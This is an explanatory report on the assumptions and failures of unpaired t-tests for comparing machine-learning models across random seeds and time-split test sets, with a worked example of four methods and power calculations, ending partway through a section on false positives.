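# Unpaired t-tests for comparing models on small and time-split test sets: assumptions, failures and alternatives

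## What is being compared, and why scores vary

An unpaired t-test is a statistical test of whether two groups of measurements have different averages. It compares the difference between the averages with the variation within each group, and it treats the groups as independent samples, with no measurement in one matched to a measurement in the other. In machine learning, the measurements are usually test scores. A researcher trains several kinds of model a few times each, scores every trained model on the same held-out examples, and tests which differences in average score are larger than chance would readily produce. Papers often use bold to mark the methods "tied for best", meaning the one with the best average score and any others that the test did not distinguish from it.

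The practice takes several forms. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025), a chemistry paper, uses one fixed test set per benchmark, repeats its measurements with different random seeds, and names as winners the top model and any model "statistically indistinguishable from it". It uses Tukey's honestly significant difference test, which is related to the t-test and compares many averages at once. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on eight industrial data sets, with 15 seeds per method and test data from a later period than the training data. It accounts for the standard deviation over seeds when marking the best methods. It then checks the ranking with Tamhane's T2, which compares methods pair by pair with unpaired tests and does not assume equal variances, and finds that little changes. How far such results can be relied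 on depends on what the scores measure and why they differ.

### Models and training methods

In this report, a model is one trained predictor with fixed parameters, the internal numbers set by training. A training method is the combination of architecture, data and tuning that produces a model. Tuning mostly means choosing hyperparameters, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, distinguishes hyperparameters from parameters because the learning procedure does not fit them itself. Running the same training method again gives a different model. A repeat is one complete run of training and scoring.

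Comparing two models is different from comparing two training methods. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier and builds it into the device, so it needs the most accurate model it can find. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns what each user considers junk mail ships the learning procedure itself, which trains a new model for every customer. This company needs the best method, which it can't identify from a single model's score.

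Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, keeps Dietterich's division and ties it to the distinction between fixed and random factors in experimental design. A fixed factor has particular values that interest the experimenter. A random factor takes values drawn from a large pool, and the experimenter wants conclusions that hold for the rest of the pool. In a comparison of models, the models are fixed and the test items are random. In a comparison of methods, the training sets are random as well. To simplify the comparison of methods, Williams suggests assuming that the test set is so large that its own variability can be ignored. A test set of a few hundred items is too small for that assumption.

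Some papers explicitly separate the two questions. *Temporal Pseudo-RGB Encoding for Label-Free Detection of VEEV Infection* (2026), on detecting a virus in cultured human cells from images, reports the standard deviation over five seeds separately. For its main test, it averages the accuracy for each well (a small compartment that holds cells) over the five seeds, then compares the methods across 36 wells. Because of this averaging, the comparison is "between two procedures rather than between two particular fitted models".

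### Where the variation comes from

The random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Bethard (2022) explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* that a neural network's seed typically determines its initial parameters, and may also determine which units are switched off during training and which examples go into each small batch. What the seed controls differs from paper to paper. In the molecular-descriptors paper, it also determined which examples the deep models set aside to decide when to stop training, but for random forests it controlled only the sampling of input features. A "repeat" in that paper therefore changed more for the deep models than for the random forests.

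Changing only the training seed can shift scores substantially. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration of a Greek-language reasoning model with three different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test. The models answered deterministically, so the whole spread came from training. It was larger than every effect of data or recipe they measured. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case from safety testing, in which a small language model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

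Bethard considers it risky to compare methods by varying only the random seed, as 24 of the 85 language-processing articles in his survey did. He argues that an architecture can yield a family of models across its hyperparameter settings, and that changing only the seed samples "a small biased slice" of that family. This objection is right if the claim is about an architecture in general. It has less force against a claim about one fully specified recipe, though papers seldom word their conclusions that narrowly.

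A second source of variation is the choice of training data. Dietterich notes that adding or deleting a few examples can change the resulting classifier a good deal, especially if it is a decision tree. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the effect of the data with that of other sources. On five tasks, from image classification to predicting how peptides bind to immune molecules, they varied one source at a time over 200 training runs and held the rest fixed. Redrawing the data changed scores the most. Changing the initial parameters generally produced less than half as much variance, and changing the order of the training examples produced about as much as initialisation did. They also repeated the automatic hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search procedures, and on average this contributed as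 much variance as initialisation.

But they redrew the training and held-out examples together, so part of that variance comes from a third source, the choice of test items. If a model has a true accuracy of p and its errors on n test items are independent, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 75 per cent and 200 items, that is 3.1 percentage points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula matched the variation they observed on three classification tasks reasonably well, which suggests that the limited size of test sets accounts for most of the data effect. If the errors are correlated, the true spread is wider than the formula gives.

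Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the opposite order of importance. Item sampling gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, while scores ranged over 7.7 points between seeds. The results do not conflict, because their test set had 1,000 items and one of their three training runs scored about eight points low (three runs are too few to say how often that happens). With a short test set and a stable training procedure, item sampling would matter more than the seed.

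Whether item sampling counts as error depends on the claim being made. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure for anyone who plans to use a model on new cases.

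The fourth source is the period the test items come from. Dietterich's list does not include it, because he assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution (his fourth item is mislabelled test data, which sets a minimum error rate for every model). Time-stamped data often violates that assumption. Rubachev and colleagues plotted model errors over time and found that they rose for insurance sales and Moscow house prices, fell for loan defaults, and were higher at particular times of day for restaurant cooking times. Adding test items from the same months would make the score for those months more precise, but would not show how the score changes in other months.

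When a researcher trains each method with five seeds on one training set and scores every model on one test set, only the seed varies between repeats. The other three sources of variation still affect the scores, but each is held fixed, so the spread among each method's five scores does not reflect them.

### Time splits

A time split uses earlier data for training and later data for testing. It is meant to imitate deployment, where a model is used on cases that did not exist when its training ended. A random split mixes the dates, so a model can train on examples from the same days as its test items, or from later days.

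*SIMPD* (Landrum, Beckers and colleagues, 2023) describes time splits as the gold standard for validating models meant for medicinal-chemistry projects. The order of the compounds matters more than their dates, because chemists design later compounds using what they learned from earlier ones. The late compounds therefore differ systematically from the early ones, and a useful model has to cope with the difference. Random splits tend to overestimate performance in this setting, while splits that train on the compounds with the most chemically similar neighbours and test on the more isolated ones tend to underestimate it.

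The overestimate can be large. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker from about 3.88 million records taken at one-second intervals. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. With a random split, two tree-based methods, random forest and XGBoost, reached 0.99 and 0.98. With a chronological split of the same records, their scores fell to −0.36 and −0.10. Nearly every test second in the random split had a neighbouring second in the training data, so the models could succeed by interpolating. Simple linear models improved under the chronological split, so the choice of split changed the ranking as well as the scores. Rubachev and colleagues saw a milder effect, in which XGBoost lost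 part of its lead over neural networks when the test data came from a later period.

Time splits make uncertainty harder to measure because they are harder to repeat than random splits. Landrum and colleagues could make ten random splits of each data set by changing the seed, and report a standard deviation over the ten. Each data set had only one temporal split, with the oldest 80 per cent for training and the newest 20 per cent for testing, so they entered its standard deviation as zero. The zero reflects the lack of repeats, and the score is still uncertain. Moving the cut-off date gives a few more splits, and Rubachev and colleagues made three per data set for one of their experiments, but this requires a long enough record and retraining the model at each cut-off.

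### A running example

Suppose a team trains models using four methods, A to D, with five seeds per method and data up to a cut-off date. It scores the 20 models on the same 200 items, all dated after the cut-off and arriving in 20 weekly batches of ten. The figures are invented accuracies in per cent, so one item is worth half a percentage point.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
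|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.0 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 0.79 |
| B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 0.79 |
| C | 72.0 | 76.0 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 2.50 |
| D | 73.0 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 0.50 |

The highest single score in the table, 76.0, comes from C, the method with the lowest mean. A team that will deploy one model might want that one, though the score overstates its performance if the team chose it by its test results. Bethard considers it safe to choose among seeds using separate validation data. A team that will retrain every month has more reason to look at the means, and perhaps to worry about how much C's scores vary. The highest and lowest means differ by two points, or four items out of 200.

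We need the standard error to judge whether a gap of that size is more than noise. The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate, such as a mean score, would have if the sampling were repeated many times. For a mean over seeds, it is the standard deviation across seeds divided by the square root of the number of seeds, which gives 0.35 points for A and 1.12 for C. These figures describe how much each mean would vary if the team trained again with new seeds and kept the same 200 items. If the team kept one model and drew 200 new items, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, assuming independent errors. When two models are tested on the same items, some of that uncertainty cancels in the difference between their scores, because a hard batch lowers both.

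A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. For methods A and D, it might be that their accuracies are equal when averaged over all the seeds the team could have used. Dietterich's null hypothesis for methods also averages over randomly drawn training sets and test items. The test computes a statistic from the data, a number that grows as the data depart from the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that every other assumption behind the calculation must also hold. A small p-value can therefore come from a real difference or from a false assumption, such as that related scores are independent.

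Researchers conventionally declare a difference when the p-value is at or below 0.05. If all the assumptions hold, this cut-off gives a 5 per cent false-positive rate, which is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of repeats, and falls as the scatter grows. From the scatter they found between seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration for 90 per cent power to detect a difference of 6.3 points.

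When a test has low power, calling two methods "tied" can be misleading. A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the methods are equal because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, the same data are usually compatible with many differences besides zero. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of significance tests are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

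Method A has the highest mean in the table. Which of B, C and D, if any, are tied with it for best?

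## How the unpaired t-test works and what it assumes

The team could answer that question with unpaired t-tests, comparing A with one other method at a time. Each test divides the difference between two mean scores by an estimate of how much that difference would vary if the team retrained both methods with new seeds. If the ratio is large, variation between seeds alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

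### From the gap to the p-value

Let x̄ be a method's mean score, s its standard deviation across repeats, and n the number of repeats. For A and B, the difference in means is x̄₁ − x̄₂ = 74.5 − 73.5 = 1.0 point.

The next step is the standard error of that gap. Suppose that A's scores vary around a long-run average with variance σ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Variances of independent quantities add, so the total of five independent scores has variance 5σ². Dividing the total by 5 to get the mean divides its variance by 25, which leaves σ²/5. The same rule gives the variance of the gap. If the two groups are independent, the variances of their means add, even though the calculation subtracts one mean from the other, because an error in either mean shifts the gap. Nobody knows the true σ, so the researcher puts s in its place:

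SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For A and B, s² is 0.625 in both groups, and the standard error is √(0.125 + 0.125) = 0.5. The test statistic is the ratio

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / SE

which here is 1.0/0.5 = 2.0.

To turn t into a p-value, we need to know how t would vary if the two methods had the same long-run average. If the scores were normally distributed (bell-shaped) and the team knew the true σ, the ratio would also be normally distributed and would fall outside ±1.96 in 5 per cent of experiments. But a standard deviation estimated from five scores can easily be too low, which puts t too far from zero. The t distribution, which describes a normal quantity divided by an independent estimate of its own standard deviation, allows for this by giving extreme values more probability than the normal distribution does.

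The cut-off for t depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the data hold about the variance. The deviations of A's five values from their mean must add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth, and A contributes four degrees of freedom. B contributes four more. With eight degrees of freedom, t falls outside ±2.31 in 5 per cent of experiments when there is no true difference. The cut-off rises to ±2.78 with four degrees of freedom and ±4.30 with two.

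The two-sided p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero in either direction. *PRISM* (2025), a paper on searching financial documents, writes it as twice the area of the t distribution below −|t|. For t = 2.0 with eight degrees of freedom (five seeds per method), it is 0.08, which is above 0.05, so by the usual convention B is tied with A. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap, 1.0 ± 2.31 × 0.5, runs from −0.15 to 2.15 points, so A could still be better by four items in 200.

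A one-sided test counts only differences in one direction, which halves the p-value to 0.04, so the methods no longer count as tied. Its false-positive rate is 5 per cent if the researcher chooses the direction before seeing the scores, but 10 per cent if the researcher first checks which mean is higher and tests in that direction. Researchers who mark the methods tied for best in a table use the scores to identify the best one, so a two-sided test is safer.

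### Student's version and Welch's version

William Gosset published the original t-test in 1908 under the name Student. The two-group version that carries this name assumes that both methods have the same variance, and it pools the two groups to estimate it:

s_p² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

The standard error is then s_p √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), with n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom.

Welch's t-test drops the assumption and keeps the two variances apart, as in the formula for SE above. The ratio then no longer follows a t distribution exactly. The Welch–Satterthwaite equation gives the degrees of freedom of the t distribution that comes close to it:

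ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

The degrees of freedom in Welch's test are usually not a whole number. They lie between n − 1 for the smaller group and Student's n₁ + n₂ − 2, so with five repeats per method they range from 4 to 8. They equal 8 when the two methods' scores have the same spread, and approach 4 when one method supplies nearly all the variance, because the steadier method's scores then tell us almost nothing more about the noise.

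When both groups have the same number of repeats, Student's and Welch's t-tests give the same standard error, so their t statistics are identical and only the degrees of freedom differ.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | t | Student: degrees of freedom, p | Welch: degrees of freedom, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 8, 0.08 | 8.0, 0.08 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 1.17 | 1.71 | 8, 0.13 | 4.8, 0.15 |
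| A and D | 1.5 | 0.42 | 3.59 | 8, 0.007 | 6.8, 0.009 |

Both versions of the test show a significant difference between A and D, but not between A and B or between A and C, even though C has the lowest mean of the four. C ties with A because its scores vary so much that a two-point gap is not significant, while D's scores are steady enough that a smaller gap is.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, overstates how much the choice between Student's and Welch's tests matters for its data. It compares the effect of intervening on a selected group of neurons with the effect of intervening on random groups, using 500 questions for each. The spreads are very different (0.1994 against 0.0021 for one model), and the paper chooses Welch's test because Student's would be "badly anti-conservative", or produce too many false positives. But because both groups have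 500 measurements, the two tests give exactly the same t. Welch's test has about 499 degrees of freedom instead of 998, which barely changes the cut-off for significance.

The choice between Student's and Welch's tests matters much more when the groups differ in size. Suppose a team has 15 runs of a steady method with a standard deviation of 0.5 and, because training is expensive, only three runs of an erratic method with a standard deviation of 2.5. The means differ by two points. Student's test pools the two variances, weighting each by its degrees of freedom, which are 14 for the steady method and two for the erratic one. The pooled variance is only 1.0, far below the erratic method's 6.25, so Student's standard error is 0.63, t is 3.2 and p is 0.006. Welch's standard error is 1.45, so t is 1.4 with two degrees of freedom and p is 0.30. If the team instead had 15 erratic runs and three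 steady ones, Student's standard error would be 1.48 against Welch's 0.71, and Student's test would miss differences that Welch's could detect. Welch's test is the sensible default because it loses little power when the variances are equal.

In Welch's t-test, a t further from zero can have a larger p-value, because the degrees of freedom can differ between comparisons even when the sample sizes are the same. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a new language model design and compares it with three others, using three training runs per design and one-sided Welch tests. Against one design, t is −6.78 and p is 0.0017. Against another, t is −7.88 but p is 0.0022. These figures imply about 3.6 degrees of freedom for the first comparison and about 3 for the second, and with fewer degrees of freedom, the same t gives a larger p.

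### What the test assumes

The calculation makes four assumptions, and Student's version also assumes equal variances. The most important assumption is that the repeats within a method are independent, meaning that knowing how far one repeat falls from the method's long-run average doesn't help predict how far another will fall. Dividing by n in the standard error is valid only if this holds.

*The Latent Bridge* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, has 12 scores for each condition, from three seeds with four episodes each. The agents always choose the action they rate highest, so all the episodes from one seed are often identical. Twelve such scores hold little more information than three. The paper gives no p-value when neither of two conditions varies, and uses Welch's test when both vary and look roughly normal. But some scores can still be duplicates in conditions that do vary, and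 an n of 12 then overstates the evidence. If each of A's and B's five scores appeared four times, the means wouldn't change, but the standard error would fall from 0.5 to 0.23, t would rise to 4.4, and p would drop from 0.08 to about 0.0001.

Repeats need not be exact copies to cause trouble. If every pair of repeats has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With five repeats and a correlation ρ of 0.5 between scores, the variance of the mean is three times the σ²/n that the test uses, which inflates t. As n grows, this variance approaches ρσ² rather than zero. Correlated scores also sit closer together than independent ones, so s underestimates σ and inflates t further.

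A similar problem arises when the "repeats" are resamples of the test set. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Gehlot, Rapberger and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that predict which assumptions in a formal argument are acceptable. On one benchmark, the networks found 95.7 and 89.9 per cent of the acceptable assumptions, and Welch's test gave t = 4.18 and p = 0.001. The ten scores per network appear to come from ten bootstrap samples (random resamples) of the 95 test problems, with 71 problems in each, and not from ten trained models. The standard deviation over such samples is already a rough estimate of the standard error of the score, but Welch's formula still divides it by √10. Without that division, t is about 1.3, which is weak evidence of any difference. Drawing 40 bootstrap samples instead of ten would have roughly doubled the reported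 t without any new test problems or trained models.

Whether repeats count as independent also depends on the claim. The scores from A's five seeds are independent draws for a claim about retraining A on this training set and scoring it on these 200 items, but not for a claim about new items or other training sets.

The two methods' scores must also be independent of each other. The variance of the gap between the two means is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the unpaired test sets the covariance to zero. If, for example, seed 3 gives both methods an awkward ordering of the training data and lowers both scores, the covariance is positive, so the test overstates the standard error and misses real differences. A negative covariance makes the test understate the standard error and produce false positives. As Williams points out, a patient in a drug trial can usually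 receive only one of the drugs, whereas a machine-learning researcher can give every method the same training and test data. The unpaired test suits the drug trial but ignores the matching between runs that share the same data.

Each method's repeats must come from one fixed distribution, so the training recipe must stay the same from run to run and runs must not be selected by their scores. If a researcher adjusts the learning rate after the second seed, the mean of five scores describes no single method. If she trains eight models and reports the best five, the mean goes up and the spread goes down, and both changes favour the method. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* takes the run behind its main results and adds two more with new seeds, changing only the initial parameters and the order of the data. That meets the assumption as long as the researchers did not choose the main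 run for its score.

Finally, both versions assume that the individual scores, or at least their means, are approximately normal. If the scores are normal and the variances are equal, Student's t follows the t distribution exactly, even with two or three repeats. If the scores aren't normal, the test relies on the mean being approximately normal. An accuracy on 200 items moves in steps of half a point and can't exceed 100 per cent, but these limits matter little for scores around 74. Occasional failed training runs are a more serious problem. One of the three runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek-language model went badly, which lowers the mean score by about 2.5 points and raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 4.4. The resulting standard error is so large that the test would probably not distinguish this recipe from one that reliably scored 71. The mean of 73.8 is also a poor summary,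 since no run scored close to it.

With more repeats, the t-test depends less on the scores being normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent scores is close to normal even when the scores are not, unless extreme scores are very common. The estimate of the spread also becomes steadier. Three or five scores are too few to show whether the normal approximation is good.

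Adding repeats does not make the scores more independent. If the team ran 50 seeds per method and found the same means and spreads, the standard error of the difference between A and B would fall to 0.16 and t would rise to 6.3. That would be very strong evidence that A beats B on average on these 200 items. But the gap would still be two items, and the extra 90 training runs would provide no information about how the methods compare on other items.

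### Why authors choose it

To run an unpaired t-test, a researcher needs only the mean, standard deviation and sample size for each model. These are enough to calculate t, the degrees of freedom and p. Papers often report these numbers, so a researcher can test a new method against an old one without the old code, models or individual predictions.

In *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction*, Yang, Swanson and colleagues (2019) introduced the neural network behind Chemprop, a software package for predicting molecular properties, and tested it on 19 public and 16 company data sets. Where they could, they compared models with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test based on ranks. They considered it the stronger test because it compares two models molecule by molecule. The test needs each model's prediction for every test molecule, which they could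 not easily get for the models from two earlier studies. For those comparisons they used what they called "the weaker Welch's t-test", also one-sided.

They had a stronger reason than missing files to use Welch's test when they compared ways of splitting the data. To find out whether a chronological split is harder than a random one, they had to compare scores on different test molecules. Those scores can't be paired by molecule, even when every prediction is available, so an unpaired test matches the design of the comparison.

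The two tests also used different numbers of scores. Yang and colleagues evaluated most data sets on ten random splits and the largest on three, to limit computation. For the Wilcoxon test on classification tasks, they divided the test molecules into 30 equal parts and computed a score on each, which gave 30 pairs instead of three or ten. For Welch's test, they used only the scores by split. They considered the comparison with one earlier study fair on ten public data sets. By Welch's test, their model was better on five of these, worse on two and not significantly different on three. Some of those three may show no significant difference only because the test had low power. The scores were also not fully independent, because random splits of one data set reuse many of the same molecules.

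In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) studied whether training with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its training data, harms some groups of people more than others. They ran one-sided Welch tests on the main table of an earlier paper by de Oliveira and colleagues, which reported results on five data sets. The tests needed only the published numbers, so no models had to be retrained. Private training without its own tuning significantly widened the performance gap between groups on only two of the five data sets.

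Sometimes even the standard deviation is missing. *Atom-JEPA* (Petersen, Tirsgaard and colleagues, 2026) compares its pretrained network with six other entries on three sets of drug-property benchmarks, one of them split by date. It uses an unpaired Tukey test to mark which methods are "indistinguishable" from the best. For one competitor, only mean errors were available, and the paper treats them as constants, as if the competitor would score exactly the same every time. This removes part of the noise from the standard error and makes a significant difference easier to find. In the running example, if B's paper had printed only its mean of 73.5, only A's variance would remain in the formula. The standard error would be 0.35, t would be 2.83 with four degrees of freedom, and p would be 0.047, so B would no longer count as tied with A.

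### What the p-value covers in recent papers

The formula works on any two lists of numbers, so the meaning of the result depends on what each number represents. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks, meaning how much their prices move from day to day. They combined four network architectures with three optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training) and trained each of the 12 combinations with 13 seeds, which controlled the initial parameters and the shuffling of the data. They tested all the models on the same 564,795 held-out observations. After correction for 66 pairwise comparisons, Welch's test found a difference in average error in only seven.

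Only the training run varied in that experiment. Each run contributes a single average error, so the sample size in the formula is 13, not the 564,795 observations. The p-values therefore apply to retraining on the same data and testing on the same days. They do not account for the dependence between dates, and they can't show whether the ranking would hold in a different period of market history.

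The 59 unresolved pairs are also not necessarily ties. Cortesi and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which look for evidence that a difference is smaller than a stated margin. The models' average errors were around 0.58, and none of the 66 pairs passed at a margin of 0.001, while 31 passed at 0.005 and 45 at 0.010.

In Demelius and colleagues' experiments, each method has five scores, one for each model in a five-fold cross-validation. Each model trains on a different four-fifths of the development data, and all five are evaluated on the same separate test set. The training data therefore vary between repeats, unlike in repeats that change only the seed. But any two of the training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so the five scores are not independent samples of the scores that new training data would give.

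*EURO-5K* (2026), on finding reporting obligations in European Union law, tests differences between models in two ways in one appendix. For smaller language models with five seeds each, it applies Welch's test to the five scores, because the spread between seeds differed, at 4.3 points for one model and 1.2 for another. For large models with a single run, it resamples the 788 test items and compares the two models on each resample. The appendix applies the same significance thresholds to both, but a p-value of 0.03 from Welch's test would apply to new seeds on the same items, while 0.03 from the resampling would apply to new items for the same trained models.

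It is possible to cover both sources at once. *Ablating Design Choices for Protein Ensemble Generators Across Structural Regimes* (2026) compares variants of a model that generates possible shapes of proteins, with three seeds for each variant and five for the base model. It extends Welch's standard error by one term:

SE² = S_d²/n + S_V²/k_V + S_B²/k_B

The last two terms are the familiar variances across seeds for the variant and the base model, each divided by that model's number of seeds. In the added term, S_d² is the variance across n proteins of the difference between the two models' errors on the same protein. More seeds can't shrink this term much, so the interval stays wide if the test set is small. As a check, the researchers split the base model's five seeds into groups of three and two and compared the groups as if they were different models. No comparison showed a difference.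 With so few seeds in each group, the check could have missed a moderate fault in the method, but it would probably have revealed a gross underestimate of the noise.

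## What three, five or ten repeats can show

An unpaired t-test uses the same few scores to estimate both the means and the spread around them. Three or five scores give a rough estimate of a method's mean and a much rougher one of its spread.

### How well a few repeats measure the spread

With five repeats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a method's true standard deviation runs from 0.60 to 2.9 times the observed value. With three repeats, it runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed value. These intervals assume that the method's scores are normally distributed. If σ is the true standard deviation and s is the standard deviation observed in n repeats, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With five repeats, this quantity lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95 per cent of experiments, so the interval for σ runs from s√(4/11.14) to s√(4/0.484).

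In the running example, method A's standard deviation of 0.79 is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.47 to 2.3 points, and C's 2.50 with anything from 1.5 to 7.2. C's sample variance is ten times A's, but even if two methods were equally variable, one sample variance would be at least 9.6 times the other in 5 per cent of comparisons between two sets of five scores, so the evidence that C is less stable is weaker than it appears from the table.

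With few repeats, a method often looks more stable than it is. With three repeats, the observed standard deviation is less than half the true one in 22 per cent of experiments. The figure is 9 per cent with five repeats and about 1 per cent with ten.

A t-test on three normal, independent repeats has the same 5 per cent false-positive rate as a test on 30, because the t distribution sets higher cut-offs when there are fewer repeats. Real differences are harder to detect with so few repeats, however.

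### The smallest significant gap

If two methods have n repeats each and the same observed standard deviation s, the standard error of the gap between their means is s√(2/n). In the equal-variance test, the gap is significant at the 5 per cent level when it exceeds t* × s√(2/n), where t* is the cut-off for 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The smallest significant gap is therefore t*√(2/n) standard deviations. For three repeats, this is 2.78 × √(2/3) = 2.27 standard deviations.

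| Repeats per method | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | Smallest significant gap, in observed standard deviations | True gap detected 80% of the time, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 4.30 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.27 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.46 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.94 | 1.32 |

Going from two repeats to three nearly halves the smallest significant gap, mainly because the cut-off drops from 4.30 to 2.78. Beyond ten repeats the cut-off barely changes, so halving the gap again takes about four times as many runs. If the two methods have different spreads, s is the square root of their average variance, and Welch's test requires a somewhat larger gap. With five repeats and nearly all the variance in one method, the smallest significant gap rises from 1.46s to about 1.76s.

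Suppose the team in the running example had stopped after three seeds. A would lead D by 1.33 points, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.82. The smallest significant gap would be 2.27 × 0.82 = 1.85 points, so B, C and D would all count as tied with A. With all five seeds, A leads D by 1.5 points and the threshold is 0.96, so D no longer counts as tied. Running fewer repeats tends to enlarge the group of methods "tied for best", which benefits an author whose own method came second.

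### Power

If the true gap between two methods equals the smallest significant gap, the observed gap falls below that threshold in roughly half of experiments, so the power is about 50 per cent. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which requires the larger true gaps in the last column of the table. With five repeats per method, the true gap has to be about two standard deviations to reach 80 per cent power.

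The usual planning formula starts from the gap δ that a researcher wants to detect. The true gap has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to reach the cut-off, and another 0.84 standard errors beyond it so that 80 per cent of observed gaps are large enough. Setting δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

repeats per method. If scores have a standard deviation of five points between seeds, detecting a gain of five points takes 16 seeds per method, three points takes 44, and two points takes 99.

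The formula uses the normal distribution, so it underestimates the number of repeats needed when n is small. For a gap of two standard deviations it gives four repeats, but a t-test needs about six. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained game-playing agents with and without memory, using the same 30 seeds for both. From how much the differences between paired runs varied, he calculated that detecting a gap of 20 percentage points in success rate takes three seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. The last two figures are close to what a t-test requires. But with three pairs of runs, a t-test would detect a 20-point gap only about 40 per cent of the time, and it would need five pairs to reach 80 per cent.

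Power also depends on what a study measures. Reveron-Fonseca's figures are for the success rate at the end of training. When he instead scored each run only on whether the agent had "acquired" the task, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs took 93 seeds instead of 11. Replaying the same saved agents changed the result for eight of the 30 runs with memory, so much of the noise came from evaluation rather than training.

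A power calculation needs a standard deviation, which usually comes from a pilot experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running about ten seeds in the pilot and basing the calculation on the smallest improvement that would matter. With ten seeds, the true standard deviation could still be 1.8 times the estimate. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the main experiment could need more than three times as many as planned.

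A power calculation should not use the observed gap from the experiment it is meant to judge. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) points out that such "post-hoc" power only restates the p-value, so a non-significant gap will always seem to have come from a weak test, whether or not a real difference exists.

### Why weak tests exaggerate

A test with low power also exaggerates, on average, the differences it detects. Suppose A's true advantage over B is one point and both methods have a true standard deviation of 0.79. With three seeds per method, the power is 0.22. The observed gap usually has to be well above one point to reach significance, so the average gap is about 1.7 points in experiments that find a significant advantage for A. With five seeds, the power is 0.42 and the average significant gap is 1.4 points. With ten, they are 0.76 and 1.1 points.

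Card and colleagues applied the same argument to language processing with a comparison of two models on a test set of 500 items. The better model is two points more accurate, and the models are both right or both wrong on 90 per cent of items. The test has a power of only about 0.25, and the average significant result overstates the advantage by a factor of 1.9, so it shows a gap of nearly four points. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 0.80 and the exaggeration factor falls to 1.1. Their example varies the number of test items, not seeds, but selecting only significant results exaggerates the advantage in the same way.

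Significant results from weak tests are also more likely to favour the wrong method. Both problems get worse if researchers publish only their significant results, because the unlucky experiments are then missing from the literature. A significant gain measured over three seeds will probably be smaller on retraining.

### False positives at small sample sizes

The 5 per cent false-positive rate depends on the test's assumptions, and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) have checked how well it holds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got p = 0.0016 for the difference between the groups. The comparison used scores from throughout training, not just the final ones, and a single split cannot show how often such results occur.

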